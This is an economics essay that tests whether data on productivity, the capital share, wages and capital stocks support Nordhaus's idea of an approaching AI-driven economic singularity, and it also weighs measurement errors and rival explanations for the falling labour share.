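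AI is nevertheless one of the proposed explanations. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* connects the jump in 2025 with heavy business investment in AI. Such investment might make firms more efficient, which would raise TFP, or it might just give each worker more equipment, like the bakery's second oven. The whole improvement since 2019 is 0.7 percentage points. With capital earning 40% of income, an investment boom could account for all of it if capital per hour grew about 1.75 points a year faster than before, even if AI had made no one better at their job. The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and few firms can have reorganised their work around it by early 2023.

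The mix of workers may also have changed. Suppose 80 workers each produce $60 of output an hour and 20 each produce $20. The average is $52. If ten of the low-output workers lose their jobs, the average rises to about $55.60, almost 7% more, though nobody has become more productive. Something like this happened in 2020, when restaurants and hotels closed.

The choice of starting date therefore matters. The Productivity Institute (2026), a British research body, finds that productivity grew by 2.0% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, but by only 1.3% a year from the first quarter of 2021. Roughly half of the gain came in the first five quarters. The return of lower-output workers, which reversed the earlier effect, probably explains part of the slow growth that followed, so neither starting date is neutral. The institute also finds that manufacturing productivity grew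 by only 0.3% a year from the end of 2019. A pickup that largely missed factories could come from software that helps office workers, but it could also come from a change in the mix of jobs.

The business cycle can raise output per hour much as automation does, because firms don't hire and fire in step with their sales. When demand recovers, existing staff produce more before firms recruit. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours grew at 0.1%, which is consistent with either a cyclical recovery or automation. Several years of data should help distinguish them, because a cyclical gain fades when hiring catches up, while a gain from automation should last.

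Only a much larger rise could rule out ordinary explanations. The Foundation for American Innovation fitted a textbook forecasting model to quarterly GDP growth from late 2020 to 2025 and calculated the range in which 99% of outcomes should fall through 2027. Quarterly growth at a 5% annual rate would be inside the range, and growth at 10% would be well outside it. Elon Musk has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which can be tested clearly against GDP data. An OpenAI employee's more modest forecast, growth above 5% in 2027, could come true without showing that anything fundamental had changed. Even a quarter of 10% growth would need further examination, since economies also rebound quickly from financial crises, wars and epidemics.

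### When a slowdown hides an acceleration

Flat productivity growth would be misleading if automation were speeding up while something else slowed growth down. Nordhaus begins his paper with several old reasons to expect stagnation, including that the world may have run out of great inventions and that an ageing society may innovate less. Gordon makes a version of the first argument. Computers could keep improving in either case.

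Suppose new ideas become harder to find, so that the same number of researchers adds less to productivity every year. Growth from ordinary progress slows from 1.5% a year to 0.5% over two decades. In the same period, automation's contribution rises from zero to 1 percentage point a year. Total productivity growth stays at 1.5%, so an economist looking only at the total would miss the acceleration in automation.

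Ageing slows GDP growth mostly by reducing the share of the population that is of working age, so total hours worked grow more slowly. It need not reduce output per hour, which is a reason to prefer productivity to GDP growth, the benchmark Kurzweil used. Ageing does reduce productivity if an older workforce also invents less or adopts new methods more slowly. Heavy spending on reorganising work around a new technology can also hold measured productivity down for a while, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve.

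The sceptic replies that these forces can offset only a limited amount of growth. If other sources of progress add 1.5 points to productivity growth, losing them entirely removes only 1.5 points. In the second row of the table, information capital's contribution rises by that amount in about 17 years. After that, total growth must exceed its starting rate even if all other progress has stopped. On the slower path in the first row, the same rise takes about 42 years, but that path doesn't reach a singularity this century. Harder research and an ageing workforce could therefore delay the signal of a fast approach by less than two decades.

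### What the statistics might miss

Defenders of the singularity have often blamed slow measured productivity growth on flaws in the statistics. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity figures, and Nordhaus thinks the remark holds almost as well three decades later. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued in 2015 that devices, apps and other Silicon Valley innovations were producing an explosion of productivity that went unappreciated because "we don't have a good way to measure it".

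Kurzweil now makes a similar defence. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, but attributes much of the slowdown to information products that GDP leaves out. The computer his old university bought in 1963 added its full price of $3.1 million to GDP, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds only a few hundred dollars.

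The complaint is partly right. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so missing an improvement in quality makes them overstate inflation and understate output growth. Nordhaus gives the mobile phone as an example. As of 2016, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for improvements in phones. The camera in an iPhone 6 cost about $20 to make and was about as good as a separate camera selling for $100 to $200. Given that people take twenty times as many photographs as before, Nordhaus roughly estimates the unrecorded benefit of phone cameras at $25 billion a year.

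Official statistics have always missed some growth, but this could hide an acceleration only if the error were growing. If they understate growth by half a point in every decade, the true rate is half a point higher throughout and still isn't accelerating. Leonard Nakamura argues that the error is growing, in a paper summarised on the website of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. He says that growth increasingly takes forms that GDP doesn't reflect, such as free goods and advances in gene sequencing, and that official figures increasingly overstate inflation as a result. He sees a possible sign of this in the yields on ten-year government bonds, which were only about 1% at the time. Overstated inflation would make the real return on these bonds look lower than it was. But low yields have many possible causes, so this is indirect evidence at best.

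Nordhaus tries to limit the size of the measurement problem by asking who buys the technology. In 2002, American purchases of domestically supplied information technology totaled $1,217 billion, about 11% of GDP, with businesses buying 77% and consumers 23%. If an airline buys software that is better than the statistics record and uses it to fill more seats, it carries more passengers with the same measured inputs. The gain then appears in the airline's productivity, even though statisticians missed the improvement in the software. On this reasoning, gains can go unmeasured only in the 23% that consumers buy.

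The argument works best for things that firms use up in production. When a firm buys a computer as an investment, GDP counts the computer as output, so understating its quality understates output directly. The firm's later gain from using it doesn't fully offset this. The argument also relies on measuring the buyer's output accurately. Nordhaus notes that this is a fair assumption for steel and corn but much less so for finance and health care. If better software helps a hospital diagnose patients more accurately and nobody measures the improvement in their health, the gain is missing from the measured output of both the software maker and the hospital.

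He then looked for the hidden gains in the productivity of industries outside information technology, using official estimates for 1987 to 2014. TFP grew by 7.6% a year in computers and electronic products and by 2.7% a year in air transport, the next fastest industry. His table has 28 industries besides computers and the information industries. TFP growth was faster after 2000 than before in only 9 of them and slower in the other 19.

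This is the best evidence against a large hidden acceleration before 2014, at least in industries whose output is easy to measure, but it does not cover the years of modern AI. Nordhaus's data package for the 2021 article contains an industry file with the same name and date as the one behind the 2017 table, so the published test very probably stops in 2014 too.

Free internet services are harder to value because consumers pay nothing for them. In 2015 Nordhaus put their uncounted value at about 0.7% of GDP, which he converted into 0.04 percentage points of growth a year. He left the estimate out in 2017. Kurzweil's estimate is much larger because he values the time that people spend on social media. By this method, American users received more than $1 trillion of benefits in 2019, while GDP included $36.1 billion of advertising revenue.

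Time is a poor measure of what social media added, because people who weren't scrolling would have done something else they enjoyed. Many would have watched television, which was also free to viewers, so GDP left out its value too. Even the full trillion-dollar estimate was about 5% of American GDP in 2019. If the benefit built up from nothing over fifteen years, it added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests a simpler explanation, that vastly more computing power has added so little to output because each further improvement is worth less to users.

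### A misplaced decimal point

Nordhaus makes an arithmetical error in his upper bound on how much productivity growth the statistics miss in consumer information technology. Information technology amounts to 11% of GDP and consumers buy 23% of it, so their purchases are about 2.5% of GDP. He assumes that the statistics understate productivity growth for these products by 10% a year, which he calls "surely an upper bound". The effect on the whole economy is then 2.5% of 10%, or 0.25 percentage points a year, but his 2015 and 2017 texts both give 0.025%.

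Another calculation in the same appendix confirms that this is a slip. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated that official figures understated the growth of telecommunications services by about 2 points a year because statisticians were late to include mobile phones. Nordhaus applies this to communications products that make up 2.3% of consumer spending and correctly gets 0.05 points a year. The mistaken calculation involves a measurement error five times as large in a category of similar size, so its effect can't be half as large.

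Nordhaus uses the figure to conclude that mismeasurement "hardly makes a dent" in the productivity slowdown. That would be true at 0.025 percentage points but not at 0.25, which would raise TFP growth between 2000 and 2014 from 1.0% to about 1.25% a year, nearly the 1.3% average for 1949 to 2014. This is the most favourable case for the critics, because it uses his upper bound and assumes that growth was not similarly understated in earlier decades, when cars, medicines and televisions were also improving.

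His conclusion about the singularity holds whichever figure appears in the published article. On the fast path in the table, growth rises by almost two percentage points in twenty years. The corrected upper bound for consumer technology and the estimate for social media based on Kurzweil's valuation add up to about 0.55 points, and the two overlap. Measurement errors of that size could hide the first several years of such a path, but not two decades of it. The errors could grow as consumers spend more on technology. If such purchases doubled to 5% of GDP and the statistics still missed 10% a year, the upper bound for consumer technology would rise to 0.5 points.

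## What a slowly rising capital share shows

The capital share was the only one of Nordhaus's tests that gave an approximate year for the singularity, around 2100. That estimate depends heavily on the period of data he includes. The capital share can also rise by half a percentage point a year under either very fast or ordinary growth.

### The projection

In the 2017 draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus fitted trends to the capital share from 1948 to 2015 for the whole economy and for non-farm business, letting the trend change in either 1990 or 2000. His projection used the whole-economy trend with a change in 2000, which gave a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year. At that rate, the share would rise from about 40% in 2015 to 80% in 2100.

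The other estimates in the same table lead to very different dates. Nordhaus reads the coefficient after each break as the new trend. But his caption speaks of "breaks in the trends", which would normally mean that the coefficient is the change in the trend, so that one has to add it to the earlier trend. Starting from a share of 40%, the two readings give these waiting times:

| Data and break | Trend before the break (points a year) | Coefficient after the break | Years to 80%, as Nordhaus reads it | Years to 80%, if it adds to the earlier trend |
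|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, 2000 | −0.02 | 0.47 | 85 | 89 |
| Whole economy, 1990 | −0.03 | 0.19 | 211 | 250 |
| Whole economy, no break | 0.03 | – | 1,333 | – |
| Non-farm business, 2000 | −0.10 | 0.42 | 95 | 125 |
| Non-farm business, 1990 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 190 | 667 |
| Non-farm business, no break | −0.04 | – | Never | – |

Nordhaus's margin of 20 years either way holds only if the capital share rises by between 0.38 and 0.62 points a year, so it covers little more than small changes to a sample that starts around 2000. Moving the break to 1990 delays the projected singularity by about 125 years. An economist fitting the same line in 1999 would have found the capital share falling slightly and would have projected no singularity.

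We can't tell from the printed figures which reading is right. A trend fitted to the whole period is roughly a weighted average of the trends before and after a break, and a break in 1990 puts about two-thirds of the weight on the earlier trend. For the whole economy, adding the coefficients implies an overall trend of 0.03, which matches the table, while Nordhaus's reading implies 0.04. For non-farm business, only his reading fits. The non-farm row also has a positive t-statistic beside a negative coefficient, so it contains at least one misprint. The choice of reading moves the headline date only from 2100 to 2104.

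The choice of sector matters more. Nordhaus based his projection on the whole economy, which includes owner-occupied housing and government capital. He considers non-farm business better measured and closer to what he means by capital income because it excludes both. With the same break, non-farm business data would have given a date of 2110 or 2140.

### The share since 2015

The capital share has since risen further. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes labour's share of non-farm business income, which newspapers often describe as a share of GDP. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) reports that it fell from 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9% in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947. UA.News' later *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) gives 52.8%, evidently after a revision. So about 47% of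 non-farm business income now goes to something other than labour.

The estimated rate of change again depends on the starting point. According to CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026), workers' share was more than 65% just after the Second World War, 57.7% in early 2020 and 54.1% in early 2026. It has therefore fallen by 0.6 points a year since 2020. Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, gives averages of 62.4% for the 1980s and 55.5% since the start of 2020. Between the midpoints of those periods, the share fell by about 0.18 points a year.

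The capital share would have to rise 33 points to go from 47% to 80%. That would take 55 years at the pace since 2020, 70 years at Nordhaus's 0.47 points a year, and more than 180 years at the slower pace since the 1980s. If the share kept rising as fast as it did between the first two quarters of 2026, it would reach 80% in about ten years. That last projection is not credible, but it extrapolates from a past pace just as the others do.

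Revisions add to the uncertainty. Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported a labor share of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026 as a record low. The Bureau had announced a lower figure in January, but explained that it had since revised that number. In June it lowered the first-quarter figure to 53.7% (Quartz, 2026), and UA.News now reports 53.6%. The first-quarter revisions total half a percentage point, about as much as the share changes in a year on Nordhaus's trend.

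### The straight line and the model

A straight line looks like a crude way to project a share that can't exceed 100%, but over this range it is close to what Nordhaus's model predicts. Call the capital share divided by the labour share the odds of the capital share. With 40% going to capital and 60% to labour, the odds are two-thirds. From the share formula given earlier, with σ again the elasticity of substitution, it follows that

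growth of the odds = ((σ − 1)/σ) × growth of effective capital per worker

annual rise in the share = share × (1 − share) × growth of the odds

If the elasticity is 1.25 and effective capital per worker grows by 13% a year, the odds (capital's share divided by labor's) grow by 0.2 × 13 = 2.6% a year. Capital's share then rises by 0.4 × 0.6 × 2.6 = 0.62 percentage points a year when it is 40%, 0.65 points when it is 50% and 0.42 points when it is 80%. For the share to go from 40% to 80%, the odds must increase sixfold, which takes about 69 years at this rate. The share rises by an average of 0.58 points a year over that period.

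A rise of half a point a year is therefore roughly consistent with the early phase of Nordhaus's simulation. But output per worker grows at the capital share times the growth rate of effective capital per worker, so here it would grow by 0.4 × 13% = 5.2% a year. American productivity growth has been less than half that.

One can also run the calculation backwards and ask what elasticity would reconcile the observed rise in the share with the observed growth. Suppose that output per worker grows by 2% a year:

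1. Effective capital per worker must be growing by 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5% a year.
2. A rise of 0.47 points at a share of 40% means that the odds are growing by 0.47 ÷ (0.4 × 0.6) = 1.96% a year.
3. So (σ − 1)/σ = 1.96 ÷ 5 = 0.39, and σ is about 1.64.

That is well above the 1.25 that Nordhaus assumed. The calculation also attributes all productivity growth to capital. If better skills or methods also made each worker 1% more effective every year, effective capital would grow only 2.5% faster than effective labour, and the elasticity would have to be about 4.6. For the period since the end of 2019, with productivity growing by a little over 2% a year and the share rising by 0.6 points, the elasticity would have to be about 2, also above Nordhaus's figure, even if all productivity growth is attributed to capital.

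The same path of the capital share can thus go with very different rates of growth. Each row of this table has the share rising by 0.47 points a year at first and reaching 80% after 92 years:

| Elasticity | Growth of effective capital per worker | Growth of output per worker at a 40% share | Growth of output per worker at an 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| 1.25 | 9.8% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
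| 1.5 | 5.9% | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

The last column assumes that effective capital keeps growing at the same pace. In the full model, investment responds to output and eventually speeds up growth, by an amount that depends on the saving rate and on how quickly machines improve. Still, growth of 20% a year at a capital share of 80% requires effective capital per worker to grow by 25% a year. Effective capital grew that fast in Nordhaus's simulation because he assumed rapid technical progress. An economy that started from 2% growth with an elasticity of 1.64 could reach the same capital share while growing at around 4%, which is too slow to count as a singularity.

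In its July 2026 update, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the rising capital share as strong evidence of a transformation and output and productivity growth as neutral. In Nordhaus's model the capital share and growth should move together, so the different ratings are a reason to look for other causes of the rising share.

### Rises that don't involve automation

Nordhaus warned that his estimates were probably an upper bound on the real rise in the capital share, because some analysts suspected that much of the estimated increase came from housing or poor measurement. He also wrote that economists did not understand the rise well enough to connect it with a rapid improvement in capital.

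When rents rise faster than other prices, the capital share of the whole economy goes up, even if no firm has bought a machine. This is because national accounts treat a family that owns its home as a landlord renting to itself. They add the imaginary rent to national income, and almost none of it counts as labour income. In a 2015 study that Nordhaus cites, Matthew Rognlie found that housing accounted for the entire postwar rise in the capital share, net of depreciation, in the large developed economies. Outside housing, an earlier fall and a later rise had roughly cancelled out.

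Higher depreciation can raise the measured capital share without making owners any richer. Suppose a firm's output is worth $100, of which $60 goes to workers, $10 replaces worn-out equipment and $30 is left for the owners. The capital share includes the replacement spending, so it is 40%. If the firm switches to computers that become obsolete sooner, it may need $15 for replacements and have to earn $105 to leave workers with the same $60 and owners with the same $30. The capital share is now 43%, but the owners still receive a third of what remains after depreciation. A shift from buildings to computers would raise the measured share for the whole economy in the same way.

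Self-employment causes a different problem, because a plumber who owns her van earns a single income from her work and her equipment. Nordhaus's definition counts all of it as capital income. If a company hires her at the same pay, the capital share falls, though she does the same work with the same van. The official labour share avoids this by counting part of such income as labour income, but statisticians have to guess how much. In 2013, Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin concluded that about a third of the published fall in the American labour share came from the method used to split this income.

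They thought offshoring was the most promising explanation for much of the remaining fall in labor's share. An American company that designs and assembles phones pays both engineers and assembly workers. If it moves assembly to another country, its remaining American income comes mostly from design, patents and brand, and a smaller share of that income goes to wages. Foreign workers have replaced the American assembly workers, which is not evidence that machines will soon replace workers. But the worldwide fall that Karabarbounis and Neiman documented included some countries that received offshored work, so offshoring is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

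The accounts themselves also changed. Statisticians used to treat most spending on software and research as a cost of production, like electricity, but they now treat it as investment, which adds it to output. If a firm produces $100 of goods, pays $60 in wages and has its programmers write software worth $8 for its own use, its output becomes $108, and the labour share falls from 60% to under 56%. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng calculated in 2020 that this change explained the whole decline in the American labour share. Their result weakens Nordhaus's test less than it might seem to, because software is information capital and his model predicts a growing share of income for its owners. But the accounts can't show whether the software replaces workers or whether firms just employed more of them to write it.

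Cheaper capital goods are the only explanation on Nordhaus's reading list that clearly fits his model. Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the worldwide fall in labour's share to them. If they also account for half of the rise in the American capital share since 2000, the part that fits his model is about 0.24 percentage points a year. At that rate, the capital share would take about 170 years to rise from 40% to 80%.

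These corrections push the projected date back, but they also make the projection less meaningful. If the rise came from rents and accounting, the process Nordhaus describes hasn't visibly begun, and we can't infer from the speed of the rise how fast that process would go once it did. Suppose that by 2040 AI raises the elasticity to 2 and effective capital per worker grows by 12% a year. The capital share would then rise from 47% to 80% in 25 years. It would initially rise by 1.5 points a year, three times Nordhaus's trend. Despite the revisions, that should be clear within a few years, about two decades before the share reached 80%.

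### Market power

Growth depends on the output elasticity of capital, α, which is the weight on capital in the growth equation. Statisticians can't observe α directly, so Nordhaus uses capital's share of income instead. The two differ when firms have market power.

Suppose a bakery sells $100 of bread and pays $60 of it in wages. Its only competitor closes, and it raises its prices by 10% without losing customers. Its sales rise to $110 while wages stay at $60, so the labour share falls from 60% to 54.5% and the measured capital share rises from 40% to 45.5%. The ovens are no better than before, and another oven would add no more bread than it would have before the price rise.

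Let μ be the economy-wide ratio of price to the cost of producing one more unit. With constant returns to scale, the labour share is (1 − α)/μ, and the rest appears as capital income. If α is 0.4, the measured capital share is 40% when μ is 1 and 45.5% when μ is 1.1. A rise in μ from 1 to 1.1 over twelve years would produce almost exactly Nordhaus's trend. If μ reached 3, the measured share would be 80% with α unchanged. Growth would still not accelerate, because the growth equation uses α rather than the measured share.

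Employers' power over wages has a similar effect. If workers have few other job options, a firm can pay them less than they add to its output. CBS News lists weaker unions among economists' explanations for the falling labour share, along with tax changes that favour investors and executives. Weaker unions could shift income from workers to firms without making capital more productive.

Profits seem to explain much of the recent change. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a research group, told CBS News that corporations' workers received 79.1% of corporate income in 1979, 77.8% at the start of 2020 and 71.3% in the first quarter of 2026. Their share fell 1.3 points in the first four decades and 6.5 points in the next six years, though it may have swung widely between those dates. Corporate income doesn't include the rent homeowners are counted as paying themselves or the earnings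 of self-employed people, so neither can explain the fall since 2020.

### AI and the fall since 2020

Several commentators think AI is part of the reason. Scheid writes that productivity is rising and workers' share is falling "thanks at least in part to increased adoption of AI". UA.News cites Raymond Robertson, an economist at Texas A&M University, who says automation is displacing some workers while productivity continues to rise. Daily Sabah mentions AI only as a potential cause. These are reasonable guesses, but none of the three reports separates the effect of AI from the effects of other events after 2020.

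Inflation explains a good part of the latest fall in the labour share, which drops when hourly pay, adjusted for prices, grows more slowly than output per hour. Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site, reports that the Bureau's measure of real hourly compensation fell at an annual rate of 3.1% in the second quarter of 2026. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 1.4% on the first estimate. Together, these changes would lower a labour share of 53.7% by about 0.6 points over three months, compared with an actual fall of 0.8 points. Falling real pay accounts for two-thirds of the 0.6 points. The calculation is approximate because the Bureau uses consumer prices to adjust pay, while the labour share depends on the prices that businesses charge.

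Real pay had already fallen at an annual rate of 1.4% in the first quarter. Talking Points Memo reported that the war in Iran had raised oil and gas prices to their highest level in years. When prices jump, wages usually take time to catch up, and the labour share falls in the meantime. If inflation is the main cause, the labour share should partly recover as workers negotiate higher pay, but it should stay low if firms have permanently replaced workers with software.

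AI could also raise the capital share without replacing workers. A company that makes scarce AI chips can charge far more than they cost to produce, and its profit counts as capital income even if its customers haven't found a use for the chips. Such profit, which comes from the kind of market power described above, would be evidence that AI is valuable or that investors expect it to be, but it would not raise the output elasticity of capital across the economy.

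The labour share also began falling too early for recent AI to explain most of the decline. Fortune (2026) reports a share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, against an average of 55.6% for the 2020s. But that average was already almost seven points below the 1980s average, and most of that drop came before ChatGPT. It is quite possible that AI has contributed since 2023, but the national figure alone can't distinguish its effect from that of inflation or higher profit margins. A better test would compare businesses that adopted AI early with similar ones that didn't.

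### Would full automation take the share to 100%?

Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the capital share would approach 100% once machines could do all the work. Their argument does not rely on the trend. Philip Trammell is an economist at Stanford who works on the lab's tracker, and Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. Their essay responds to Thomas Piketty, who had argued that capital accumulation tends to increase inequality without limit.

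Trammell and Patel think that Piketty was wrong about the past because capital and labour complement each other. A third hammer, for example, is of little use to someone with two hands. As capital accumulates, each additional unit earns less, and the total income of capital owners falls relative to wages. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to the owners of oases in a desert. One owner who digs a new well gets richer, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

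Several kinds of evidence suggest that capital has not readily replaced labour. The capital share in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for a long time, which would be a coincidence if capital readily replaced labour. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that it does not in the United States. Inventors also mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. If an economy had a hundred workers and a thousand robots that did the same work equally well, making the robots 1% better would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% better. Finally, if capital could already do without labour, each technical advance could permanently raise the growth rate, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate.

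They argue that all this would change once robots and computers could work without people. Robots would remain useful as their number grew, and the share of income going to their owners would rise towards 100%. They don't say when this will happen. On this view, accumulating more of the old kind of capital should have lowered its share, so the slow rise since 2000 isn't the beginning of the process. The line to 2100 therefore describes an economy that still needs people, and we can't use it to predict when that will change.

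In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts much of this argument but disputes its conclusion, because a rising capital share need not approach 100%. If it becomes easier to substitute capital for labour, capital's share may well rise, perhaps from 30% to 70%. Labour's share would vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital kept growing relative to labour for ever.

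Capital can keep accumulating forever only if savers always find it worthwhile to buy another machine. Albrecht supposes they want about 3% a year for postponing consumption, on top of whatever the machine loses in value. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model makes it obsolete. He thinks a loss of 30% a year is plausible, which would bring the required return to 33%. If the return on one more machine ever falls below that, accumulation stops, possibly when the capital share is 70% or 80%.

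In the model, with an elasticity of 2 and fixed technology, the return on capital falls as machines multiply, but never below some minimum. If the minimum is above 33%, saving continues forever and the capital share approaches 100%. If the minimum is 25%, saving stops when the capital share reaches 25 ÷ 33, or about 76%. Output per worker then doesn't grow at all, so even a very high capital share would not prove that a singularity had arrived.

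Albrecht's limit depends heavily on the assumption that technology is fixed. In Nordhaus's model machines keep improving, so the minimum return rises too. If that return started at 25% and grew by 10% a year, it would pass 33% in about three years. Albrecht answers that rapid progress also makes machines obsolete faster. But a constant rate of improvement adds only a constant amount to the return that savers require, while the return itself keeps rising. The limit would last only if progress slowed, or if something that machines can't multiply, such as land, held returns down. Either is possible, but needs a separate argument.

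In the later paper *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell (2026) considers another reason the labour share might stay high. People may want some things, such as a concert with human musicians, because a person made or performed them. He uses a simple formula to show that even a mild taste for such things could keep the share high. In his example, machine-made goods can give a consumer up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, and each further unit of either adds less than the one before. With one unit of each available, labour receives 9% of spending. Its share rises to 52% if machine-made goods become five times as plentiful, and to 99% at ten times, because people then have so many machine-made goods that they would pay almost nothing for another.

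Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero in the long run. Human services will compete not only with machine-made goods but also with unspoilt beaches and other natural resources, which will stay scarce too. Some uses of machines depend on having more than an opponent does, as in war or in court, so demand for them may never run out. Time is also limited, and someone who spends an evening with a mediocre human band gives up an evening of something better. In the United States, spending on arts, entertainment and recreation is 1.1% of GDP, and less than 0.6% of GDP goes to wages in that sector. Human performance would have to expand enormously to replace the wages people now earn from other work.

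If a large share of spending went to human services, the capital share would be a poor warning of a growth explosion, but growth of 20% a year would also be harder to reach. For example, if 60% of spending went to human services whose quantity didn't increase, the other 40% would have to grow by 50% a year for the whole economy to grow by 20%.

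## Other economic series that should move before a singularity

Nordhaus's model also has implications for what firms own, what their capital costs and what they pay workers and lenders. His figures for these series in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* and its 2015 version stop around 2012. Most of them moved in the wrong direction for a singularity after 2000:

| Change per year | 1960–1990 | 1990–2000 | 2000–2012 |
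|---|---|---|---|
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | −1.4% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| Real wages, whole economy (last period to 2013) | 1.8% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Real wages, private business (last period to 2013) | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| All private capital relative to output | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| Information-processing equipment relative to output | 6.4% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Software relative to output | 18.2% | 10.2% | 3.2% |

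### Information capital

If firms keep replacing other inputs with computers and software, computers and software should make up a growing share of firms' capital, and eventually almost all of it. Information-processing equipment and intellectual property together made up 4.6% of private fixed assets in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012. The share grew by about 1.5% a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2150. In the model, however, the ratio of this capital to all other capital grows at a steady rate, and projecting that ratio puts the 80% mark in the 2230s.

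The category includes much more than computers and software. Its equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers, and its intellectual property includes films and all kinds of industrial research. Information-processing equipment and software alone were 5.2% of private assets in 1990 and 5.3% in 2012. Nearly all the growth in the category's share after 1990 therefore came from research and entertainment, and the test was barely positive on the narrower measure.

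A different problem makes the projection too pessimistic. The 80% threshold in Nordhaus's simulation is a share of income, but he applies it to a share of the capital stock. Computers lose value quickly, so they have to earn more per dollar than buildings do. Suppose owners want a 5% return after depreciation, and a building loses 2% of its value a year while a computer loses 30%. A $100 building must then earn $7 a year, and a $100 computer $35. With these figures, information capital would receive 80% of all capital income once it made up about 44% of the stock. On the broad measure, that would happen around 2110 instead of 2150.

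More recent data are slightly more favourable to a singularity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks information-processing equipment as a share of all business equipment, excluding buildings. That share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since risen, but only to its early-2000s level.

### Capital prices and wages

In the model, machines get cheaper relative to workers because each dollar buys more effective capital and because wages rise. In the early phase of the simulation described above, with a capital share of 40%, the price of effective capital falls by 10% a year relative to output while wages rise by about 4%. Capital therefore becomes about 14% cheaper each year relative to labour, and this decline speeds up as wage growth accelerates. The actual decline was never more than 1.5% a year, and it slowed to 0.5% after 2000.

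Even that small decline seems to have come entirely from rising wages. If Nordhaus used the same whole-economy wages in both calculations, capital goods became slightly more expensive relative to output in all three periods, by around half a percent a year. Wage growth slowed by 0.9 percentage points after 2000, which accounts for almost all of the slowdown in the price series. His 2015 count includes the two slowdowns as separate failures, although they are largely the same.

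The price index also has a weakness as a test, because it would be slow to register a change that began in computing. Nordhaus reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. This hardly affects an index of all capital, because firms spend so much more on buildings. Buildings and other structures make up more than three-quarters of the private assets in his tables, and they haven't become cheaper in the way computers have. Nordhaus would answer that a technology's effect on the economy depends on how much people spend on it. That is a good answer about the past, but it doesn't make the index any quicker to register a new change.

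Slow wage growth is evidence against an approaching singularity if people remain hard to replace, because wages in the basic model accelerate along with output. But if machines could replace workers completely, wages would stay low however fast the economy grew, so slow wage growth would be little evidence against a singularity.

The average wage can also hide opposite changes in different groups, so it makes sense to look at particular occupations. Nordhaus considers one scenario in which machines replace unskilled workers and the reverse, in which computers diagnose patients and teach classes while people plug in the machines. In the second scenario, professionals give up their professions, everyone becomes an unskilled worker, and pay is more equal than in the first.

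The Stanford Digital Economy Lab does this with payroll records from 25,000 American firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a recorded occupation in November 2022. Since then, among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, it has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The youngest group made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so even a sharp fall in its employment would barely affect national figures.

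Researchers still disagree about whether AI caused the fall. The lab cites a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found the same pattern by age but no link to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the decline in junior hiring to remote work. If AI is responsible, the payroll records are an example of automation that begins in particular jobs well before it is visible in average wages.

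### Capital relative to output

Nordhaus expected capital per unit of output to rise faster and faster. Whether it should rise at all depends on whether one counts machines or effective capital.

Take the usual case of constant labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and machines that improve by 10% a year. Suppose that effective capital grows by 13% a year when the capital share is 40% and by 25% when it is 80%. The growth equation then gives these results:

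| Capital share | Growth of output | Growth of effective capital relative to output | Growth of the number of machines relative to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.2% | 7.8% | −2.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 5% | −5% |
| Almost 100% | Almost the same as effective capital | Almost 0% | Almost −10% |

Effective capital per unit of output rises 32-fold by the time the capital share reaches 80%. After that it can only triple before it levels off, because output becomes proportional to effective capital. The number of machines per unit of output falls throughout, since each machine produces more. Neither measure shows the accelerating rise that Nordhaus looked for, because even the growth rate of effective capital per unit of output falls as the singularity gets closer.

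American statisticians correct capital for quality, but imperfectly, so the official ratio lies somewhere between the two measures. Nordhaus counted its slow decline as evidence against an approaching singularity, but someone who thought the statistics missed most improvements in quality could count it as evidence for one. The Stanford lab left the ratio out of its list for this reason. It expects that some kinds of capital may multiply before automation raises output much, but that each unit of capital would eventually produce more and more.

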